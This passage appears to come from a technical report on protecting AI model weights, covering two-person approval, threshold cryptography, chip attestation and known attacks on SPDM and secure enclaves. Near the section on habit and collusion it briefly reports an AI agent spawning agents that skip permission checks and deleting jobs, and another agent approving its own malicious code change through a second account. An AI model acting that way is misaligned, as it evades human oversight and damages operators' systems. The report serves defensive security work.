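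Older versions of Ray have other gaps. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) reports that in 2.53.0 and earlier, anyone who could reach the dashboard, Ray's control page, could by default delete jobs without authenticating. Version 2.54.0 fixed this. Versions before 2.52.0 had a more serious flaw. They tried to block requests from web browsers by checking whether the User-Agent header, which identifies the sender's software, began with "Mozilla", but a browser can change that header. In August, Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the American cybersecurity agency had added this flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use.

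### The fabric between accelerators

Slurm and Ray control who can start a job. Once the job is running, its accelerators exchange slices of the model over a separate high-speed network, the fabric, which has much weaker checks. PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, has functions for communication between machines that include no authorisation step and send messages unencrypted. Its developers say these functions are only for trusted internal networks.

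InfiniBand, a common type of fabric, lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Each read request must include a 32-bit number called a remote key, which the owner of the memory has given to the reading machine. The remote key resembles a bearer token because it stays the same across messages and travels unencrypted, so an attacker who can observe the traffic and send convincing packets can reuse it. InfiniBand's packet checksums catch transmission errors but not forgery, because anyone can compute them. At 400 gigabits a second, copying a 100-gigabyte part of a model takes two seconds.

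Administrators can divide an InfiniBand network into partitions, so that machines in one can't reach machines in another. Switches can enforce this separation, which is useful for keeping two teams' jobs apart. But the central manager that assigns machines to partitions identifies each one by a number its network adapter reports, without requiring proof. Some clusters carry the same kind of traffic over Ethernet, where the network equipment can encrypt it. Inside a server or rack, NVIDIA's accelerators use direct links called NVLink, which have no login either and rely on the need to physically wire the chips together.

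These gaps exist mainly because a delay on every message slows the whole training run. Newer hardware can encrypt at close to full speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic, and the Ultra Ethernet standard, published in 2025 for AI clusters, includes optional packet encryption and authentication. A cluster that turns these on still needs a way to decide which machines receive the encryption keys.

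## Requiring two people to approve access to weights

An engineer who decides to sell a checkpoint can pass every check on her login and tokens, because she has permission to read the file. The same is true if someone threatens her into helping.

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. A thief then needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves the request without noticing anything wrong.

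### What AI developers have published

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for advanced AI and compared it to vaults that need two people with two keys to open. In the design it recommended, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Staff instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and thought even small labs could manage it.

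By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the process for weights. The company says an employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The aim was to make it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights. Temporary access also leaves the security team with fewer open routes to watch.

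Anthropic has since published less about exceptions to the rule than about the rule itself. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it extended the requirement to "other sensitive resources" but redacted a footnote to it. Its August report again listed two-party approval among ten security controls and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but the redactions prevent outsiders from knowing how often staff or programs reach the weights without a second approval. In 2025, the company named "reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work.

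OpenAI described a similar system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024). Access to sensitive resources, including weights, required approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer et al., 2020) describes Google's earlier use of such approvals for sensitive administrative work.

### One approval, field by field

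In the simplest system, the approver clicks a button on a web page, and the approval is recorded in a database. Anyone who can edit the database can forge an approval. If the approver signs the request instead, the approval becomes a challenge-response exchange that other systems can check without relying on the database.

Suppose the engineer wants to read the checkpoint saved at step 40,000 of a training run because the model got worse around then. A colleague on another team has to approve the request.

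1. She logs in with her security key and fills in a request. Her program creates a key pair for this session and attaches the public key.
2. The access service checks that she may ask for this file, picks an approver other than her, draws a nonce *N* and sends him the request.
3. He reads the request on his laptop and touches his own security key, which signs it.
4. The access service verifies the signature and forwards it with the request to the key management service.
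5. The key management service checks the signature again. It then gives the decryption key to a program that can sign with the engineer's session key.

The approver's signature is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, type, service, requester, file, action, reason, expiry, *N*)

| Field | Value in this example | Misuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Approval of access to weights | Passing off one of his login signatures as an approval |
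| Service | The production key management service | Using an approval that he gave on a test system |
| Requester | The engineer's account and a fingerprint of her session's public key | Use of the approval by another employee, or by a thief with a copied token |
| File | A hash of the checkpoint at step 40,000 | Reading the finished model instead |
| Action | Decrypt on node 212 | Decrypting the file on her laptop |
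| Reason | "Loss rose after step 38,000" | None automatically, but she can't change her story later |
| Expiry | 16:00 today | Coming back next week |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Presenting the same approval twice before 16:00 |

The file field should contain the checkpoint's hash rather than its name, since someone could give a different checkpoint the same name after the approval.

A browser won't let a security key sign arbitrary text, but the access service can send a hash of the whole request, including *N*, as the login challenge. The key's signature then covers every field in the table. The verifier needs the original request to recompute the hash.

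The expiry time only limits how long the engineer can ask for the key. It doesn't delete weights that her program has already decrypted, and even a short approval can leave enough time to copy a whole checkpoint. Approval therefore works best together with limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic also uses. Approving something narrower than a session also helps. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves that hold weights, so an approval there would cover running one tested and signed program, without giving the engineer a command line.

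### Administrators and the split key

On most systems, a server enforces dual authorisation by counting approvals. The server's administrator can lower the required number from two to one, or add a fake employee to the list of approvers. If the key management service checks the approvers' signatures, the administrator of the access service cannot forge approvals. However, the key management service's own administrators can read the decryption key from memory if the service runs on an ordinary machine.

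Companies can also require a second person to approve changes to these servers. Anthropic's October 2024 plans combined approval by several people with mandatory review of production code, so that nobody would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. A second approver makes it harder to change the rules unnoticed, but the complete key still exists on one machine.

The alternative is to split the key, so that no single person or server has enough information to use it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To split a secret number *S* among three custodians so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random number *a* and uses the line

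f(*x*) = *S* + *ax*

with all arithmetic modulo a prime. The secret is f(0), and the custodians receive f(1), f(2) and f(3).

Take the prime 97, the secret *S* = 42 and *a* = 61. The shares are

f(1) = 42 + 61 = 103, which leaves 6
f(2) = 42 + 122 = 164, which leaves 67
f(3) = 42 + 183 = 225, which leaves 31

Custodians 1 and 3 can together work out the slope of the line, *a* = (31 − 6)/(3 − 1) = 25/2. Modulo 97 this is 61, because 2 × 61 = 122, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 97. Then *S* = 6 − 61 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97.

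Custodian 1 alone knows only that *S* + *a* leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. Exactly one value of *a* fits each possible secret from 0 to 96, so the custodian cannot rule out any of them, even with unlimited computing power. Real systems use a prime of 256 bits or more, so that *S* can be an encryption key. If one custodian loses a share or leaves, the other two can still recover the key.

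A larger group can improve both security and availability. If each custodian is reachable 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of being dishonest, a 2-of-3 scheme works 97.2% of the time and has about a 0.03% chance of including enough dishonest custodians to meet the threshold. A 3-of-5 scheme works 99.1% of the time, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. These figures assume that the custodians are independent, but a flaw in the laptops they all use could expose every share at once.

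Shamir's method is vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares. The machine that combines them holds the whole key and could keep a copy, which would let one person unlock the weights alone. Shares also aren't tied to a particular use, so the custodians may believe they are unlocking one checkpoint when the key opens all of them.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove this vulnerability. Each custodian uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that anyone can check with a single public key. FROST, a widely used scheme, was introduced by Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg in 2020. The Internet Research Task Force published its specification, RFC 9591, in 2024.

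FROST builds on Schnorr signatures, which are simpler than ECDSA. A signer with private key *S* picks a secret random number *k*, publishes the curve point *R* = *k*G, and hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a number *c*. The signature is *R* together with

*z* = *k* + *cS*

Both *k* and *S* can be split into parts, because the formula only adds them and multiplies them by public numbers. In the example, custodians 1 and 3 can recover the secret as *S* = 50 × 6 + 48 × 31 = 1788, which is 42 modulo 97. The multipliers 50 and 48 depend only on which custodians take part, so each custodian can calculate them. Custodian 1 can then compute *z*₁ = *k*₁ + *c* × 50 × 6, and custodian 3 can compute *z*₃ = *k*₃ + *c* × 48 × 31.

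With *k*₁ = 20, *k*₃ = 35 and *c* = 10, the two parts leave remainders of 13 and 74, which add up to 87. Someone with the whole key who used *k* = 20 + 35 = 55 would compute 55 + 10 × 42 = 475, which also leaves a remainder of 87. The custodians have therefore produced the same signature without either learning the whole key, 42.

The full protocol has two rounds:

1. Each participating custodian picks two secret random numbers and sends the matching curve points to a coordinator.
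2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and all the points. Each custodian checks the message and returns a part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

Each custodian uses two random numbers because, with only one, a dishonest custodian who took part in many signings at once could choose points that combined into a forged signature. FROST prevents this by mixing each custodian's two numbers in a way that depends on the message and on everyone's points. As with ECDSA, a custodian who reuses the random numbers can leak their share.

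The coordinator can block a signature but can't forge one, and it can't get the custodians to sign a different action if they read the message. RFC 9591 describes key creation only by a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key at the start. Custodians who don't want to trust a dealer can generate the key jointly with a separate protocol.

A signature can't decrypt a checkpoint, so a company would use FROST to control the key management service, which would release the checkpoint's key only after two of the three custodians signed the order. The service's administrators could still get the key. The custodians can exclude them too by using threshold decryption, which applies similar arithmetic to an encrypted file key. Each custodian computes a partial result, and the file key first appears on the machine that combines these results. Custodians may want proof of what software that machine runs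 before they send it their results. Splitting a key among custodians can also protect the keys that sign licences for chips.

Threshold signatures make some investigations harder because a FROST signature doesn't show which two custodians made it. Separate signatures identify both people, so they are probably better for routine requests to read a checkpoint, where the company wants a record of who approved what. Split keys make more sense for a few master keys that staff rarely use.

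### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its rule on control AC-3(2) in a NIST catalogue of security measures, which tells organisations to enforce dual authorisation for actions they choose. For SL5, the draft emphasises operations that involve the most capable models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. It calls for technical enforcement through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". An ordinary approval server could therefore meet the requirement, even though its administrators might be able to bypass it. Split keys are the safer option against the state attackers that the draft is meant to address.

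At least one of the two people must be a custodian with clearance at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because a determined state can deceive a private company's staff vetting. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms where staff can reach protected systems, and a constant escort for anyone without the top clearance.

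In its notes on the control, NIST advises rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and warns about emergencies in which waiting for a second person would endanger the public. An AI company can avoid much of this problem by requiring two people to grant access to weights but only one to revoke it, so a night-shift engineer can cut off a suspicious job without waiting for a colleague.

### Habit, collusion and false screens

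An approver who sees twenty reasonable requests a day will soon approve them without reading. In a related task, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use too long. Those reviewers were honest and knew the field, so approvers in a hurry are unlikely to do better.

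The best remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would let the engineer run a standard diagnosis without asking for approval. A company can also send approvers an occasional fake request that they should refuse.

People sometimes remove approval steps because they are a nuisance. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start further agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A rule that the storage or key management service enforces is harder to skip than a prompt on the user's side.

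Two people who collude can defeat dual authorisation, but the rules for choosing the approver affect how difficult this is. If an engineer can pick anyone from a list of 20, she needs only one accomplice on it. If the service picks at random, that accomplice gets her request one time in 20 on average. She would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance of reaching the accomplice, and honest colleagues would probably see most of them. Random selection helps only if her stated reason would look suspicious to an honest approver, since with a plausible reason she doesn't need an accomplice.

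Two accounts may also belong to one attacker. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, where anyone could open an account, and used another account it controlled to approve the change, according to ai.rud.is. A company can make this much harder by handing approvers their security keys in person, although an administrator who can enrol approvers may still be able to add a fake one.

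A company has to look at behaviour over time to catch colluding staff. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders. Such a search could reveal, for example, that the same two people keep approving each other's requests.

An honest and careful approver can still sign the wrong request if the screen shows a different one. Malware on the approver's laptop can display a request for an old checkpoint while the security key, which has no screen, signs one for the newest model. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency this way from the exchange Bybit, although its wallet needed several people's signatures. They had tampered with the wallet's web page, so the signers saw a routine transfer while their devices signed a change that gave away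 control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Requiring more signers doesn't help if they all look at the same tampered page. Adkins and colleagues make a similar point about company laptops. These usually run the same centrally managed software, so an attacker who breaks into one person's laptop can often break into the approver's too. Google therefore asked for confirmation of sensitive actions on a separately secured phone. The phone has to receive the full request, show it and sign exactly what it shows. An attacker then has to compromise both the laptop and the phone, which run different software.

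## How a chip proves its identity and state

After two people approve decrypting a checkpoint on node 212, the key management service receives a request from a machine that identifies itself as node 212. The machine could belong to an attacker, or it could be the real node running software altered to copy whatever it decrypts. The service can't rely on answers from the machine's software, because malicious software can give the same answers as unaltered software. The evidence has to come from a part of the hardware that the software cannot change.

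### A key in the silicon

Chipmakers write a secret into each chip during manufacture, usually by burning microscopic fuses, one for each bit. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read the fuses. The first code the chip runs sits in read-only memory, so no update can alter it. This code and the secret form the chip's root of trust, on which every later check depends.

The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first one, and so on up to the maker's root certificate. A verifier with a trusted copy of the root can check any chip the maker has certified.

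This shows which chip is answering, but not what software it is running. For that, the chip uses measured boot. The read-only code loads the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), computes its hash and records the hash before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it. Many systems combine these measurements into one running value:

M_new = Hash(M_old ‖ Hash(next component))

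Changing, removing or reordering a component produces a different final value. A malicious component can add records, but it can't erase the record of itself, because the previous component made that record before running it.

Secure boot is a related check in which the chip refuses to run firmware that its maker hasn't signed. An attacker can still install an old version with a known flaw, because the maker's signature on it remains valid. Measured boot lets a remote verifier detect the old version and reject it.

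Attackers can get around this too if the signing key is the same for every version. They install the old firmware, exploit its flaw to steal the key, and then sign a report that claims the newest version. Researchers did this to an early generation of AMD's server processors. AMD responded by tying the key to the firmware version, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip has a secret root seed, and each piece of firmware has a security version number *v* from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip gives firmware version *v* the seed hashed 255 − *v* times:

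seed(*v*) = Hash^(255 − *v*)(root seed)

Version 8 therefore gets a seed that the chip has hashed 247 times, and version 9 gets one hashed 246 times. Hashing the version 9 seed once gives the version 8 seed, but nobody can reverse the hash to get from 8 to 9. An attacker who breaks into version 8 can sign reports for version 8 and below, but a verifier that requires version 9 will reject them.

These proofs depend on trust in the chip's maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting programs from the machine's owner, users must trust that the silicon contains no backdoors, the root keys are safe, the security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and AMD's certificate service issues authentic certificates.

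### The attestation exchange

In remote attestation, a chip proves its identity and state to a verifier elsewhere. It is a challenge-response exchange with more in the signed message:

1. The verifier sends a nonce *N*.
2. The chip puts *N*, its measurements and its firmware versions into a report and signs it with an attestation key, *s* = Sign(*ak*, *N*, measurements, versions).
3. The chip returns the report, the signature and its certificates.
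4. The verifier checks them before it trusts the machine with anything.

| Check | What the verifier compares | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The number in the report with the one it has just sent | An old report, perhaps from before somebody changed the software |
| Signature | The report with the public key in the chip's certificate | A report that the host invented or edited |
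| Certificates | Each signature in the chain, up to its own copy of the maker's root | A key that the attacker generated |
| Revocation | Each certificate with the maker's current list | A key that the maker knows to be compromised |
| Reference values | The measurements with a signed list of expected ones | A genuine chip running modified or outdated firmware |

A report that passes all five checks shows which code the chip loaded, but the AMD primer stresses that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. If a program has a bug that writes decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, its measurements will still match the reference values. A report about startup doesn't show whether an intruder has since broken into the running program. The verifier must also make sure the report comes from the machine at the other end of its connection, because an attacker can relay a report from a genuine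 machine.

### NVIDIA's H100

A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or alter. On server processors it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The host's administrators can start and stop it but can't read its memory. NVIDIA extended this protection to its accelerators with the H100.

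NVIDIA has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed more of it by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, recording its messages to an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some details of what happens inside the chip are still inferred.

Each H100 has a unique Device Identity Key stored in its fuses. According to evidence Gu and colleagues gathered, only one security processor on the chip can read it. When the chip starts, it derives a separate attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key, much as in AMD's scheme. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports.

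The verifier described by Gu and colleagues runs inside the confidential virtual machine that will use the accelerator. It works through the following steps:

1. It collects five certificates. The accelerator supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity, and the driver supplies the other three (provisioner, model and root).
2. It throws away the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
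3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
4. It requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records, and checks the signature.
5. It downloads signed files listing the expected measurements for the driver and firmware versions that the report names, and compares them.

If everything matches, the user can switch the accelerator into a state in which it accepts work.

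Data still travels from the processor to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, which the host can tap. The driver and the accelerator therefore set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for communication between hardware components. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 are for the engines that copy data in and out of the accelerator, with separate keys for each engine, direction and level of privilege. The virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the accelerator decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. Each channel uses a new counter value for every message, so a host that replays an old message causes an error.

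In confidential mode, the accelerator also closes nearly all of its control registers to the host. Gu and colleagues read every address in the main register window, and 7.94% returned a value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 fields whose purpose NVIDIA has not documented.

Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the encrypted traffic. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the accelerator but not the queue information around them, so a malicious host can watch activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They found no leak of weights, but they marked the security of the path the weights take as unknown because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

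The threat model assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system and startup firmware, tamper with PCIe traffic, install different firmware on the accelerator or pull it out of the server. The design doesn't guarantee availability, because the host can always shut the machine down. It also doesn't cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside, where the weights are unencrypted. Gu and colleagues consider this very difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring against criminals, but a state in RAND's OC5 category could afford to ruin a number of chips while practising.

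The design also depends on the CPU, because an H100 can't use confidential mode without a confidential virtual machine, which has full control over the H100's configuration. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection therefore gains control of the accelerator too.

### What Blackwell changed

The H100 was poorly suited to protecting large models, which need many accelerators. Its first confidential-computing software allowed only one accelerator per virtual machine. A later mode allowed several, but it encrypted only the PCIe traffic and left the NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections could read parts of the model in transit.

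Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced throughput when running models by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40% with some standard settings. When training on eight accelerators, throughput fell by 10 to 13%, entirely because communication between them was encrypted. That would make a 100-day training run up to about two weeks longer. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. They also left out traffic between servers, which a large training run depends on.

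A remote verifier now needs a report from the processor and one from each accelerator. According to Asad and Grunseid, an accelerator releases its session keys only after the chain of checks succeeds.

Blackwell's hardware is also designed to support Trusted I/O, which lets an accelerator that has proved its identity read the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the shared buffer, and with it the risk that programmers forget to encrypt data they put there. The software needed for this is arriving slowly. Linux added its first support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues found in the notes to a recent NVIDIA driver that both generations still used the buffer. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its next platform, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing across a whole rack of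 processors and accelerators.

### Accelerators that check each other

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft adapts NIST control IA-3, which requires systems to identify and authenticate devices before connecting to them. NIST leaves the method open and mentions network addresses as one possibility, although an attacker can easily copy an address. For accelerators in a weight enclave, the draft requires cryptographic proof anchored in a hardware root of trust, for both local and remote connections. Accelerators must authenticate each other before they exchange data, "without host-mediated trust", meaning without relying on the host processor. They must also be able to attest their identity and configuration to a remote party, so that whoever sends the weights can first check the recipient.

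The draft doesn't prescribe a protocol. An exchange between accelerators A and B that met the control could look like this:

1. A sends B a nonce, and B sends A one of its own.
2. Each signs a message with the other's nonce, both identities, its boot measurements and its half of a key exchange.
3. Each checks the other's certificates and measurements against a list in its own protected memory.
4. Both derive a key and encrypt everything they send each other with it.

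An intruder with full control of the host could block this exchange but not add a fake accelerator to it. The remaining difficulty is in step 3, because somebody has to load the list of acceptable firmware into each accelerator and change it after every firmware update. Anyone who can change the list unnoticed can admit a bad chip, so changes to it should require the same two-person approval as access to the weights.

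No commercial accelerator fully meets the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell relies on the processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. They see more promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator isolates its own memory and the processor doesn't have to be trusted. They advise AI companies to approach chipmakers while new designs can still be changed.

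The draft also raises a problem that authentication wouldn't solve. An attacker might combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent that.

### The attack on SPDM

SPDM is the obvious candidate for authentication between chips. The Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), whose members include AMD, Intel, Google and NVIDIA, develops the standard, and the groups behind PCIe and other hardware standards have adopted it. One device, the requester, starts the conversation, and the other, the responder, answers. They first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The requester can then send a nonce and ask for signed measurements, or open an encrypted session in one of three modes:

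- With certificates, the responder signs the conversation, and the requester does so as well if the responder demands it.
- With pre-shared public keys, the two sides sign in the same way, but each already has the other's public key from the factory.
- With a pre-shared symmetric key, both hold the same secret and prove that they know it.

The DMTF had published only a few pages on threats to SPDM. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), by Cremers, Dax and Naska, was the first thorough security analysis of the protocol. They used the Tamarin prover, but the whole protocol was too large for them to model at once, so they built separate models of device attestation and each session mode, and proved the main security properties of each.

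A year later, the same researchers combined their earlier models into one. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes the combined model, which has 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in the earlier ones, and 42 lemmas, the statements that Tamarin had to check. Tamarin found an attack that let someone with no keys pass as the holder of a pre-shared symmetric key. The researchers had expected the combination to be secure but hard to prove secure.

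The attack exploits a value that means different things in different modes. At the start of a session both sides compute a handshake secret. In certificate mode it comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and in pre-shared-key mode it comes from the shared key (PSK):

certificate mode: secret = HKDF(salt, *g*^*ab*)
pre-shared-key mode: secret = HKDF(salt, PSK)

In both modes, each side derives a key from the shared secret using HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret into keys. It uses that key to compute a MAC over the conversation. In pre-shared-key mode, a correct MAC proves the sender's identity, because only someone who knows the pre-shared key could have computed it. In certificate mode, anybody can take part in the Diffie-Hellman exchange, so the MAC shows only that the sender is the party who started the exchange, and the requester has to add a signature to prove who it is.

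The attacker starts in one mode and finishes in the other:

1. The attacker opens a session in certificate mode and sends *g*^*a*.
2. The responder computes the handshake secret from *g*^*ab*, stores the resulting keys and replies with *g*^*b* and its own signature.
3. The attacker computes the same keys, as any requester would. The responder still knows nothing about who the attacker is.
4. The attacker skips the last message of certificate mode and sends the last message of pre-shared-key mode, with a MAC made from the stored keys.
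5. The responder verifies the MAC, finds it correct and concludes that the other side holds the shared key.

The attack works because the responder keeps no record of which mode it is in. The attacker does not forge or replay anything. This flaw could not appear in either of the separate 2023 models, because each included only one of the two modes.

Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, the DMTF's reference implementation, by replacing one function call in the requester's code. Versions from 1.0.0 (December 2021) to 2.3.1 (January 2023) were vulnerable, as was a Rust implementation. The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It is unclear how many devices in use were exposed. Of the implementations that the researchers could examine, only those two supported pre-shared keys, and the NVIDIA attestation that Gu and colleagues describe uses certificates.

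The repair is a small check in which the responder notes whether the session started with a pre-shared key and accepts only the closing message for that mode. Cremers and colleagues added this check to their model and proved the main properties for the whole protocol, including authentication in all three modes. The proofs took less than three hours of computer time, after three to four months of human work. The DMTF added the check to both the standard and the reference code.

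They also found that an analyst who modelled the responder as a program that handles one mode from beginning to end would have missed the attack, because that program never expects a message from another mode. Cremers and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier proofs of large protocols, such as those for bank cards and Bluetooth, for the same hidden assumption. They recommend that SPDM include a label for each key's purpose when deriving it, as TLS 1.3 does, so that a key from one mode can't work in another. The standard still lets manufacturers define their own requests, and a badly designed one could undo most of the guarantees. Devices may also keep certificates from earlier connections, which could let one device authenticate under another's name.

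### Reading keys off the memory bus

The SPDM proofs assume that the attacker controls the network but can't get a device's private key. In 2025 researchers showed that, on some processors, a thief could get the key with less than $1,000 worth of equipment.

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips. In a trusted execution environment, it encrypts the data before writing it to memory, but current server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Older Intel chips for personal computers used stronger encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

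In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. They didn't need to decrypt the traffic. To compute *k*G for an ECDSA signature, the program looks up table entries using a few bits of the secret number *k* at a time. Each entry always encrypts to the same value, so the recording shows which entry the program read, and therefore those bits of *k*. Once they had all of *k*, the researchers could work out the private key from a single signature, as in EUCLEAK.

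This let them extract the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. The machine was fully updated and passed Intel's own trust checks. They could then sign reports for any software, on a computer with no protection.

The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system to steer the right data onto the one memory channel that the interposer monitors. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, worked on older memory and produced a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

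| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected products | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical access, passive interposer | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | The key for signing attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access, interposer that redirects memory | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Reading and writing of protected memory, including attestation keys |
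| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, operating system, passive interposer | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | On Intel, the key behind attestation; on AMD, keys of programs inside the virtual machine |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | Control of the host's software and startup firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The root seed behind every attestation key of the chip |

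Intel's trusted execution environments are SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's design is more exposed than AMD's to the interposer attacks because it keeps attestation keys in main memory. AMD keeps them in its security processor, so on AMD chips TEE.fail could steal programs' secrets but not the keys that prove the chip's identity.

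Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs with no protection, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA accelerator. Once they had forged the processor's report, the software they tested accepted an accelerator report from a different computer.

The researchers reported the attack to Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and plans no mitigations, while NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

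The makers are right that their documents had already excluded physical attacks, but customers buy these products largely to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the technology as able to keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute, and a cloud provider can open its own servers. The chip protects against a provider's hacked software or an administrator who snoops through software, but not against an administrator who tampers with the hardware. An AI company that rents computers is relying on the provider's guards and staff checks as well as on the chip. A company that keeps the machines in its own building has the same problem with its technicians.

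BadFuse needs no physical access. Shen and Qin first exploited a 2021 flaw in the read-only startup code of AMD's EPYC Milan processors to run their own code on the security processor. They found that the chip stops software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from burning more of them. They recovered the seed by burning fuses and watching how the derived key changed. They could also make the chip accept firmware with version number 255, whose seed is the unhashed root seed.

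AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw that was already public. That reply is unconvincing, because AMD introduced version-bound keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger reports about new firmware, and an attacker with the root seed can forge reports for every version. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, the first generation with this design.

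### When the device key leaks

An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one genuine processor can use it to request a checkpoint's decryption key. The key management service sends a fresh 128-bit nonce. The attacker writes a report containing that nonce and the expected measurements, copied from the public list of reference values, then signs it with the stolen key and attaches the chip's real certificates. The nonce and measurements match, the signature is valid, and the certificate chain leads to the maker's root. The revocation check also passes unless somebody has noticed the theft, which may be hard to notice if the attacker used a passive interposer, because that leaves the chip unchanged.

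A valid signature shows that somebody used the key. The verifier infers that the signature came from a particular chip because the maker promises that the key exists only inside that chip. If the key has been copied, a verifier can check everything correctly and still accept a signature made elsewhere. A longer nonce or a protocol with stronger security proofs can't prevent this.

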